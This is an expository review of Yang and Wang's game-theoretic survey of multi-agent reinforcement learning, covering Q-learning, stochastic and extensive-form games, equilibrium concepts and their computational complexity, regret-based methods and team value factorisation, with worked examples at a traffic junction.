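# Yang and Wang's Game-Theoretic Overview of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

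## The survey, its setting in 2020 and its use since

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, so each also has to learn about the others. MARL takes its models from control theory and its notions of success mostly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

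*An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020) surveys the field in nearly a hundred pages, excluding the bibliography. Yaodong Yang and Jun Wang posted it online in November 2020, when they were at University College London and Huawei's British research arm. Yang's doctoral research at the university dealt with settings with far more than two learners, and the text occasionally uses "I" despite having two authors. They wrote for newcomers with little background and for specialists who wanted an overview of the whole field. They argued that there was no self-contained account of the game theory behind modern MARL, and that most existing surveys were out of date and missed much of the work since 2010.

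The charge that earlier surveys were out of date is too strong, since Yang and Wang themselves describe six from 2017 to 2020, half of them about deep learning. But these surveys were narrow. One sorted methods by how they handle changing opponents, another sorted them by how agents reuse knowledge, and a third covered only cooperative games. Readers who wanted both the game theory and the recent algorithms still had to combine several sources.

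### The "booming year"

Yang and Wang called 2019 a "booming year" for MARL, citing several game-playing systems. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players in the strategy video game StarCraft II, where a player sees only part of the map and has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at every move. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five in the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in public. Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat elite professionals at multiplayer no-limit Texas hold'em. Other groups trained agents to play capture-the-flag and hide-and-seek, and reported that the agents developed tactics during training that human observers could understand.

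Yang and Wang thought the research community had taken all this rather calmly, perhaps because AlphaGo's success at the board game Go in 2016 had already met its expectations. In *A Comprehensive Review of Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) still single out AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as landmarks.

Of the three famous systems, only Pluribus faced several independent opponents. AlphaStar played one-on-one matches, and Dota 2 is a contest between two teams with exactly opposed interests. Yang and Wang concede in a footnote that even AlphaGo would count as multi-agent if one treated its opponent in self-play (practice against itself) as a second agent. The boom in multi-agent learning was mostly in two-sided contests, and a few sections later Yang and Wang complain that most methods can handle only such contests.

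### One learner

Their formal account starts from a single agent. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state and acts; the environment then moves to a new state and pays out the reward. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy that maximises

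$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

Yang and Wang justify using one number to capture everything an agent wants by appealing to the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. They admit that real decision-makers violate the axioms. The theorem also guarantees only that such a function exists. It does not specify which function a designer should write down, or establish that a discounted sum of rewards is the right form for it.

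The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the average of these numbers over the actions that $\pi$ might choose, and the two are related by

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

(Yang and Wang print this equation without the $\gamma$. It belongs there.) Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan put on a firm footing in 1992, estimates the best achievable Q-function from experience alone, with no knowledge of $P$ or $R$. After each move the agent corrects one entry of its table:

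$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right).$$

Suppose the current entry is 5, the reward received is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is $1+0.9\times 10=10$, and the entry moves a tenth of the way to it, to 5.5. With finitely many states and actions, each of which the agent tries infinitely often, the table converges to the optimal Q-function. The proof uses the fact that, for $\gamma$ below 1, the exact version of the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. It therefore has one fixed point, and the estimates converge to it. In 2015 researchers at DeepMind replaced the table with a deep neural network and reached roughly human-level play across a set of 49 Atari games.

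### Several learners

A stochastic game extends the MDP to $N$ agents. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994. Its ingredients form the tuple

$$\langle N,\ \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A^i\},\ P,\ \{R^i\},\ \gamma\rangle,$$

that is, the number of agents, the states they share, a set of actions for each agent, the transition probabilities, a reward function for each agent, and the discount factor. Everyone acts at once. The next state depends on the joint action $\mathbf a=(a^1,\dots,a^N)$, and so does each agent's reward. With $N=1$ the MDP comes back.

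With several agents, the value of a state to agent $i$ is $V^{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s)$, where $\pi^{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. Agent $i$'s best policy therefore depends on what policies the others follow. Yang and Wang illustrate this with two cars at a junction, where each driver can yield or rush. If both drivers pursue the highest possible reward and ignore each other, both rush and they crash.

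Some invented numbers illustrate what happens when the drivers are also learning. Suppose rushing past a car that yields is worth 1, a crash is worth $-10$, and yielding is worth 0. If the other car rushes with probability $p$, rushing is worth $1-11p$ on average. While the other car rushes one time in twenty, rushing is worth 0.45, and a learner correctly comes to prefer it. But the other car is also changing its behavior. Once it rushes one time in five, the same action in the same state is worth $-1.2$, and the value in the learner's table has the wrong sign.

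Nothing about the junction has changed. What has changed is the environment as one driver experiences it, in which the other driver is an ingredient:

$$P^i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}}\pi^{-i}(a^{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i}).$$

The game fixes $P$, but $\pi^{-i}$ changes as the other agents learn, so $P^i$ and agent $i$'s expected reward change too. This is the non-stationarity problem. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes fixed transition probabilities and rewards, which an agent does not have if it treats the other learners as part of its environment. The problem also arises in practice. Yang and Wang cite Ming Tan's 1993 finding that independent Q-learners do not converge in team games, even though all agents share one reward and so have no conflict. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller reported much the same in 2000, though they had a convergence guarantee for a modified method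 when state transitions are deterministic.

A partial repair is to give each agent a Q-function over joint actions, $Q^i(s,\mathbf a)$. The agent must then observe what the others do, and it still has to judge what the next state is worth when everybody will act there. Taking the maximum over actions no longer makes sense, since no agent controls the joint action. Yang and Wang write the general update as

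$$Q^i(s,\mathbf a)\leftarrow Q^i(s,\mathbf a)+\alpha\left(R^i+\gamma\,\mathrm{eval}^i\big(\{Q^j(s',\cdot)\}_j\big)-Q^i(s,\mathbf a)\right),$$

where the operator $\mathrm{eval}^i$ takes in all the agents' Q-functions and returns the worth of the next state to agent $i$. Much of the difference between one value-based MARL algorithm and another lies in what its designers put in that slot. The best-known candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

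### Games with turns and hidden cards

Models with simultaneous moves fit card games less well than they fit cars at a junction, because card players take turns and hide their cards. For games like these, Yang and Wang use a second framework, the extensive-form game. It is a tree in which each node is a player's decision or a chance event, each branch is an action, and each leaf is an ending with its payoffs.

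Yang and Wang use Kuhn poker as their example. The deck has a King, a Queen and a Jack. The dealer gives each of two players one card and puts the third aside unseen. Player one checks or bets. After a bet, player two folds or calls. After a check, player two checks or bets. A second check ends the hand, while a bet leaves player one to fold or call. A player who folds loses one dollar. Otherwise, the player with the higher card wins one dollar if both checked and two dollars after a call. A player with the Jack cannot tell whether the opponent has the Queen or the King, so the two corresponding nodes form one information set, and the player must use the same policy at both.

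Each player has six information sets (three cards, with two betting situations for each) and two actions at each set. A pure strategy specifies an action at every information set, so each player has $2^6=64$ of them. Pairing the players' strategies gives a table of 4,096 cells, before allowing for the deal. The tree has only 30 leaves, because there are six possible deals and five ways the betting can go. Yang and Wang are careless about the size of the full table, giving the dealer 24 pure strategies in one place and 32 in another, but they are right that it grows exponentially with the number of information sets. The sequence form, which is built on paths through the tree, grows only in proportion to the tree. With this form, linear programming can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree, provided the players remember their own past moves and one's gain is the other's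 loss.

### Order by type of game

Sections 1 to 4 of the survey cover these fundamentals and end with four difficulties that Yang and Wang call grand challenges. Section 5 classifies methods and reviews earlier surveys. The next four sections each cover a type of game: games in which agents have a common interest (section 6), zero-sum games (section 7), general-sum games, in which rewards may be related in any way (section 8), and games with so many agents that each can respond to the average of the rest (section 9). Section 10 lists research directions, including a paragraph on safety.

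The survey is organized by type of game rather than by algorithm, which makes sense because the type of game determines what anyone can prove. Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game quickly. For two players with arbitrary rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. The same update rule may have a guarantee in one type of game and none in another. The drawback is that a reader interested in Q-learning has to collect the material from several chapters. Yang and Wang wrote more where there were theorems to report, giving zero-sum games about twenty pages and general-sum games about eight, although most dealings between drivers, firms or states are general-sum.

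Section 5 also classifies methods by who can share information with whom. They range from each agent learning alone to a central controller running all the agents. Centralised training with decentralised execution falls between the two, with agents pooling information while they learn and then acting on their own observations. A further scheme sorts research by purpose, using five agendas that Yang and Wang took from a sceptical paper by Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager.

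The closest earlier survey, Zhang, Yang and Başar's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had already organised the theory around stochastic and extensive-form games (this Yang is Zhuoran Yang, then at Princeton). Its scope is deliberately narrower, with a focus on algorithms backed by theoretical analysis. Yang and Wang credited it as the only earlier survey to cover advanced topics such as learning over networks and very large populations, and recommended it for convergence guarantees. The advantages of their own survey are a long introduction that a beginner can follow and a wider range of methods. Researchers still sort the field by type of game. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning based game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey in Chinese, divides it into cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks. A full textbook combining the game theory with deep learning has been available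 since 2024, and a newcomer today might sensibly start there.

### The revised edition and the survey's readers

The survey has since been thoroughly revised under a new title, *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The literature index Paperguide lists the revision under Yang, Wang and Zihan Ding, though it may have left out other names. It also gives the year as 2020, which is the date of the first edition, since the revised text cites papers from 2024. The abstract no longer opens with the boom of 2019. Yang and colleagues repeat the claim that most existing surveys are outdated, which was doubtful in 2020 and is no more convincing now.

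The most substantial additions in the revised text concern games with hidden information, particularly how many rounds agents must play to approach equilibrium. Yang and Wang report a 2021 algorithm whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ games, so halving the error takes four times as many games. They also report a 2022 result that requires about $(XA+YB)/\epsilon^2$ games to reduce the error to $\epsilon$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the two players' numbers of information sets and $A$ and $B$ their numbers of actions. No method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The revision also adds material on equilibria that rely on a mediator who passes messages between players, and on using foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current AI systems, as a basis for agents that make decisions. Work by Sandholm, the co-author of Pluribus, is prominent among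 the new references.

The revised edition keeps much of the 2020 text, some of which no longer fits the new material. The account of the combinatorial challenge is almost word for word the same. Yang and Wang's 2020 estimate that MARL theory trailed single-agent theory by about ten years is also unchanged, although the book now reports several years of new theorems. The revised text describes the first guarantees for meta-learning in games, where experience of some games speeds up learning in others, and poker experiments in which it often cut the work by a factor of ten. A paragraph later, it still describes meta-learning for MARL as "uncharted territory", as the first edition did. A statement about the state of the field may therefore date from either 2020 or the revision, which is worth checking before quoting it.

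Yang later moved to Peking University and was in charge of its multi-agent work, according to *Multi-Agent* (2022), a page on the university's research themes. The bibliographic profile *Yaodong Yang* lists at least 243 papers between 2017 and 2025. Paperguide lists 146 citations for the survey under its revised title, in an undated count. Papers that cite the original title may be missing, so the figure is better treated as a minimum than as a measure of the survey's influence.

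## Equilibrium as the aim of learning, and how hard it is to reach

If every other agent keeps its policy fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP and can solve it by ordinary Q-learning. A policy that solves it is a best response to the others' policies $\pi^{-i}$. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response to the rest at the same time. Yang and Wang write the condition for a stochastic game as

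$$V^{\pi^{i,*},\,\pi^{-i,*}}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi^{i},\,\pi^{-i,*}}(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s,\ \text{agent } i \text{ and policy } \pi^i,$$

where stars mark the equilibrium policies. The policies may depend only on the current state, and the inequality has to hold from every state, including states that the agents never reach if they all keep to their policies. Game theorists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium. A discounted game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one, though the agents may have to randomise. A single agent in an MDP never needs to, but in rock-paper-scissors any predictable player loses, and the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

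### Three equilibria at one junction

The example of the two cars at a junction shows what the definition leaves open. The payoffs below are again invented, and each cell lists car one's payoff first.

| | Car two yields | Car two rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car one yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Car one rushes** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Yang and Wang name two equilibria, in each of which one car rushes and the other yields. They omit a third, in which both drivers randomise. If car two rushes with probability $p$, car one gets $1-p$ on average from yielding and $2-12p$ from rushing. These are equal at $p=1/11$, so if both cars rush with that probability, neither driver can gain by changing strategy. On average, each then gets 10/11, and they crash once in 121 encounters.

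The definition does not single out one of the three equilibria. Each driver prefers the one in which the other yields, and if both act on that preference, they both rush and crash. The randomised equilibrium treats them equally, but both would do better with a traffic light that shows green to one of them at random, with equal probability, and red to the other. Each would then average 1, with no crashes. A driver shown red gets 0 by obeying and −10 by rushing, and a driver shown green gets 2 by obeying and 1 by yielding, so neither gains by disobeying. The light produces a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by departing from its own instruction. Every outcome without a crash gives the two drivers 2 in total, so no other scheme can be better for both.

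### An equilibrium in place of a maximum

Yang and Wang summarize a family of learning methods with a formula they credit to Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso: "Normal-form game solver + MDP solver = Stochastic game solver". A normal-form game is a one-shot game written as a table, like the junction example above. When the agents arrive in state $s'$, their Q-values for each joint action there form such a table. The game solver finds an equilibrium of this game, and agent $i$'s expected payoff in that equilibrium becomes the $\mathrm{eval}^i$ term in the Q-update, where a single agent would use the maximum Q-value. The rest of the update is ordinary Q-learning, which accounts for transitions between states.

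This depends on the table having a single value. Suppose the next state is the junction, the immediate reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target for car one is then 1.8 if the solver returns the equilibrium in which car one rushes, 0 for the one in which it yields, and about 0.82 for the randomised one.

In a two-player zero-sum game the difficulty disappears, because all equilibria give a player the same payoff. Michael Littman's Minimax-Q (1994) uses this payoff, the most that the agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does:

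$$\mathrm{eval}^1=\max_{x}\,\min_{b}\ \sum_{a}x(a)\,Q^1(s',a,b).$$

Here $x(a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to its action $a$, and $b$ is the opponent's action. A linear program computes the value. Changing each entry of the table by at most some amount changes the value by at most that amount, so the discounted update is a contraction, as it is for one agent. Csaba Szepesvári and Littman proved in 1999 that Minimax-Q converges to the equilibrium value under much the same assumptions as Q-learning. But Minimax-Q plays cautiously. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it still plays each move a third of the time and breaks even, when it could win every round.

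Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, updates its values using a Nash equilibrium of the general-sum stage game. Their convergence proof assumed that the stochastic game has a unique equilibrium. Bowling showed in 2000 that this assumption was insufficient, and in 2003 Hu and Wellman repaired the proof by requiring, according to Yang and Wang, a unique equilibrium in every stage game that the agents meet during learning. This requirement is severe because it covers the provisional games as well as the final ones. Yang and Wang's own junction example does not meet it. They give this history in section 8, but in section 3 they state the condition simply as "when the NE is unique", which a reader could easily mistake for the original assumption. When there are several equilibria, Nash-Q relies on a rule such as having every agent play the first one found, which helps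 only if all the agents search in the same order.

In 2006 Martin Zinkevich and co-authors showed that a better rule would not solve the problem, because methods that iterate values cannot in general find a stationary equilibrium of a general-sum stochastic game, whether Nash or correlated. The junction's randomised equilibrium suggests why. Rushing and yielding are worth exactly the same to car one there, so it cannot tell from its own values that it should rush one time in eleven. That proportion is what keeps the other driver indifferent. At a junction it can be worked out from the other driver's table, but in a game with many states an agent may have to randomise in one state to keep another agent indifferent in a different state, and the proportions cannot be worked out from the values in the first state. Zinkevich and co-authors proposed aiming instead at cyclic equilibria, in which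 the agents rotate through a fixed sequence of policies.

### Learning without regret

Another family of methods dispenses with solving a game at every step. An agent's average regret after $T$ rounds is the amount per round by which it would have done better had it played the best single action throughout, with the others' play unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^i_T=\frac1T\max_{a^i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R^i(a^i,\pi^{-i}_t)-R^i(\pi^i_t,\pi^{-i}_t)\Big].$$

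A no-regret algorithm drives a player's average regret to zero or below, whatever the opponents do. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use such algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Let $\bar u$ be player one's average payoff, and suppose both regrets are at most $\epsilon$. Then no fixed strategy earns player one more than $\bar u+\epsilon$ against player two's average strategy, and no fixed strategy of player two holds player one below $\bar u-\epsilon$ against player one's average strategy. Neither player can therefore gain more than $2\epsilon$ by switching to another strategy while the other keeps to their average. This guarantee covers only the average strategies. The actual play may cycle forever, as it does when two players of rock-paper-scissors keep responding to each other's past moves.

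The argument works only when one player's gain is the other's loss, so that the same $\bar u$ appears in both bounds. In other games, the guarantee is only that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a fixed action. Yang and Wang blur this difference when they write that zero regret for everyone "essentially forms a NE". If the two cars take turns rushing, each averages 1. A driver would have averaged 0.5 by always yielding and −4 by always rushing, so neither has any regret. But each car's average strategy, taken separately, is to rush half the time. Two drivers who did that independently would crash in a quarter of encounters and average −1.75 each. The drivers have learned the traffic light's pattern, which depends on coordination that their separate average strategies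 leave out.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and co-authors introduced in 2008, is very effective in poker. It breaks a player's total regret into one part for each information set, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. At each set, it computes how much better each action would have done if the player had steered the game there. It then plays actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, so accumulated regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The total regret is at most the sum of the positive parts, and in two-player zero-sum games the average strategy approaches equilibrium. Yang and Wang put the limit of linear programming at about $10^7$ information sets, and report that the fastest version of this algorithm can handle games with up to $10^{14}$ states.

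### What is hard to compute

Yang and Wang extend the polynomial-time guarantee of linear programming from two-player zero-sum tables to zero-sum stochastic games, but the linear program solves only one stage at a time, and the iteration that connects the stages slows down as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Recent, faster methods for related games include the quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of results by an unreleased OpenAI model. Quasipolynomial running times, such as $n^{\log n}$, grow faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

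For two players with arbitrary rewards, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The standard problem in this class concerns a huge directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another. A second end must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is reliably faster.

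Yang and Wang write that this rules out exhaustive search "unless P = NP", which is too strong. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, equilibria would be easy to find, but nobody has shown that easy equilibria would make P equal NP. The case that equilibria are hard to find rests on the separate belief that PPAD is not contained in P.

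Yang and Wang make a larger slip in section 5, where they state that solving a general-sum stochastic game is at least PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result they cite, by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, is about deciding whether an equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomisation) exists, as they say correctly elsewhere. An equilibrium with randomisation always exists, and *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) shows that computing an approximate one is PPAD-complete, even though an agent may have exponentially many pure strategies. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class as finding an equilibrium of a single two-player payoff table. The 2021 paper, which Yang and Wang co-wrote, presents this as grounds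 for confidence in MARL for general-sum games, but it offers limited reassurance because no efficient algorithm is known even for the single table.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, and in a one-shot game it is easy to compute by linear programming or no-regret learning. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), by Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang, shows that in stochastic games with two players, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on the current state. The proof uses games in which the players take turns. Since only one player acts in each state, there is nothing to correlate, so every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find.

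That left open whether turn-taking caused the hardness. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that it did not, since the problem is PPAD-complete even when a single player controls all the transitions and each player has two actions. This also bears on an inconsistency in the survey. Yang and Wang's main text lists two-player general-sum games with a single controller among those that reduce to linear programs, but in a footnote they cite a source that limits this to the zero-sum case and suggest that the other source contains a typo. The footnote is right, because a one-state game trivially has a single controller, so the class includes every two-player payoff table.

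Parts of both hardness results depend on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. The conjecture, as described in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), is that for a kind of circuit whose gates impose approximate constraints, satisfying all but a fixed fraction of the gates is already PPAD-hard. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the original, stronger form, which requires a reduction that barely enlarges the problem. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier* still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis, so its hardness result for a constant error remains conditional.

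Giving up stationarity avoids this difficulty. In *V-Learning* (2021), by Chi Jin and co-authors, each agent stores a value for every state and time step instead of a table of joint actions. It chooses its actions in each state with a bandit algorithm, a no-regret method that uses only the reward of the action taken. After each move, the agent shifts the stored value towards the reward plus the value of the next state, adds a bonus to encourage exploration, and updates the bandit algorithm with the outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the number of samples grows with the largest action set of any single agent instead of the product of all the sets. With ten agents and five actions each, the relevant size is 5 instead of nearly ten million. But the resulting policies are correlated and depend on the history of play, so the agents need a shared signal to carry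 them out. A later decentralised algorithm by Daskalakis and co-authors removes the dependence on history, though the policies still change with time.

### How close an approximation can come

With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. An equilibrium with $\epsilon = 1/2$ can be found in three steps: choosing any row strategy $x$, finding the column player's best response $y$ to $x$, and finding the row player's best response $z$ to $y$. The column player then uses $y$, and the row player plays $x$ and $z$ with probability 1/2 each. Each player is responding optimally half the time and could gain at most 1 by deviating the other half, so neither can gain more than 1/2 on average.

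Yang and Wang gave 0.3393 as the best approximation to a Nash equilibrium guaranteed in polynomial time for two players, from a 2007 algorithm by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis. The algorithm adjusts both players' strategies to reduce the larger of their possible gains from changing strategy. When no small adjustment reduces it further, the algorithm uses the result to build a better pair of strategies. The bound was not improved until 2022, when Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the final step and reached 1/3 in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

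In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the bound to about 0.30954. The guarantees of the two earlier algorithms were already tight, so a sharper analysis could not have improved them. Li and Li used OpenAI's Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Their algorithm keeps the Tsaknakis–Spirakis descent and adds new ways of mixing the strategies it produces. Their work was prompted by a preprint by Davit Gondauri that reported beating 1/3 by $7.5\times10^{-45}$.

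A guarantee of 0.31 is still loose. The junction's payoffs span 12 units, so a driver could gain up to about 3.7 by switching strategy. Both cars yielding would meet this guarantee, although either driver could gain 1 by rushing instead.

Quasipolynomial algorithms exist for any fixed error, but Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that nothing much faster is possible below some small constant error, assuming that the path-following problem behind PPAD takes nearly exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extended this to every constant error below 1, given enough players. Any behaviour has an error of at most 1, so if the assumption holds, no better fixed error can be guaranteed in polynomial time for every number of players.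 Generative AI helped to find the 2026 proof too. In 2026 preprints, OpenAI and Claude reported algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, that would refute a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Their savings are small enough to be consistent with the PPAD assumption.

### The case against equilibrium

Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager raised a more basic objection in 2007. They found no single question that multi-agent learning was supposed to answer, and separated five agendas, each with a different role for equilibrium. In the computational agenda, learning is a way to calculate an equilibrium, so equilibrium is the aim by definition. In the descriptive agenda, researchers look for models of learning that match the behaviour of people, animals or organisations, so equilibrium matters only if their behaviour reaches it. In the normative agenda, researchers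 study which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. For instance, they might ask whether a Q-learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would gain by switching to another rule, given how its opponent learns.

Two further agendas are prescriptive: they ask how agents should learn. If the agents form a team, equilibrium analysis is rarely useful, because the designer controls them all and no agent has a motive to deviate. If they don't form a team, the aim is to earn a high reward against a specified class of opponents. Equilibrium is a poor guide to that when the opponents don't play their equilibrium strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. Peter Stone replied in the same year that even this was too narrow, since multi-agent learning can be framed more broadly than game theory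 allows.

The objection is weakest in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, which is what we want from a poker program. There is no such guarantee at the junction, where a driver who rushes as part of one equilibrium relies entirely on the other driver following the same one. The complexity results add to the difficulty, because it is odd to expect ordinary agents to reach an equilibrium that no known algorithm can reliably compute.

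Yang and Wang defend Nash equilibrium as the aim of learning with two criteria from Bowling and Veloso. A rational learner converges to a best response when its opponents' strategies are fixed, and a convergent learner's own strategy eventually stops changing. If all the agents meet both criteria, they must end up in a Nash equilibrium. This argument is sound, but it only describes where such learners could stop. It doesn't guarantee that they will stop or show which equilibrium they would reach.

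Yang and Wang accept that real agents may not be fully rational, and list alternatives: best responses to a target type of opponent, strategies that resist invasion by rare mutants, equilibria that survive small disturbances, and mean-field equilibrium for large populations. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one agent commits first and the other responds. This determines who goes first at the junction, with payoffs of 2 for the leader and 0 for the follower, provided the drivers agree on who leads. Models of bounded reasoning have agents think only a few steps ahead. A driver who expects the other to rush half the time will yield, and one who expects the other to yield will rush, so two drivers who both reason to that second step crash.

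Each alternative rests on its own assumption about the other agents, and Yang and Wang do not say when one is preferable to another. They use the five agendas to classify research, but they organize their later chapters by type of game and judge most methods by whether they converge to a Nash equilibrium. That criterion suits the computational agenda well, but it can favor the wrong methods for a designer who wants an agent to do well among unfamiliar agents.

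## From two learning agents to many

The junction has two drivers with two actions each, so a table of joint actions needs four entries per state. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$. Yang and Wang call this combinatorial complexity and list it as the first of four challenges. The second is that learning can have several objectives, such as converging or responding well to fixed opponents. The third is non-stationarity, which deep learning makes worse because most methods reuse stored experience that goes out of date as the other agents learn. Yang and Wang argue that these three problems produce the fourth, which is that most MARL algorithms can solve only two-player games, in particular zero-sum ones.

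The argument is incomplete, because finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard for two players with arbitrary rewards. A third player matters because zero-sum rewards then no longer make equilibria easier to find. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who has no choices and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards, but its equilibria are as hard to find as before. Team games are different because agents with a common reward have no conflict of interest, however many agents there are.

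### Is a shared reward enough?

Yang and Wang write that when agents share interests, each can "safely" act selfishly without considering the others' policies. They say the environment stays stationary, so single-agent algorithms still apply.

That is true of one learner that controls the whole team. It faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the joint actions, although with ten agents it has nearly ten million of them to try in every state. But agents that learn separately still change their policies when they share a reward, so the claim does not hold for them. Section 6 of the survey itself repeats Tan's finding that independent Q-learners may not converge in team games.

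Section 6 also shows that correct values may not be enough. Two agents share these rewards:

| | Agent two: left | Agent two: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one: left** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent one: right** | 2 | 0 |

Left and right each belong to one of the two best joint actions, so even agents that know the table perfectly have no reason to prefer either. If they choose at random, they miscoordinate half the time and average 1 instead of 2. Yang and Wang report a partial remedy by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, whose agents form beliefs about each other's policies. In repeated games these agents settle on an equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. In 2003 Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm went further with a method that eliminates the inferior joint actions and then has the agents coordinate on one of the rest. It converges to an optimal equilibrium in any team game. "Safely" is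 therefore accurate for a central learner, or for agents with some added way to coordinate.

### Splitting up a team's Q-function

Factorisation aims to keep the benefits of a central learner without the enormous table. During training, the agents pool their information to learn a joint Q-function built from local ones, $Q^i(o^i,a^i)$, where $o^i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Afterwards each agent simply takes its own best local action. This works if the local choices together make up the best joint action:

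$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q(\mathbf o,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a^1}Q^1(o^1,a^1),\dots,\arg\max_{a^N}Q^N(o^N,a^N)\Big).$$

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) guarantee this by making the joint value a sum, $Q=\sum_i Q^i$. Raising any term raises the total, so each agent can maximise its own term. Ten agents with five actions each then need 50 local values for a given set of observations. *QMIX* (2018) allows any monotonic combination, with $\partial Q/\partial Q^i\ge 0$ for every agent. It mixes the local values through a neural network whose weights depend on the full state, and can represent many more joint Q-functions than a sum can.

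Both forms guarantee that the local choices agree with the *learned* joint values, which may be wrong. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, demonstrated this with a one-step team game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A), but A does badly unless the partner also chooses it, so its row averages $-5.33$, while the rows for B and C average $-4$. With all nine cells weighted equally, the best-fitting additive table assigns about $-6.2$ to (A, A), $-4.9$ to cells with one A and $-3.6$ to the rest. Each agent therefore avoids A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8.

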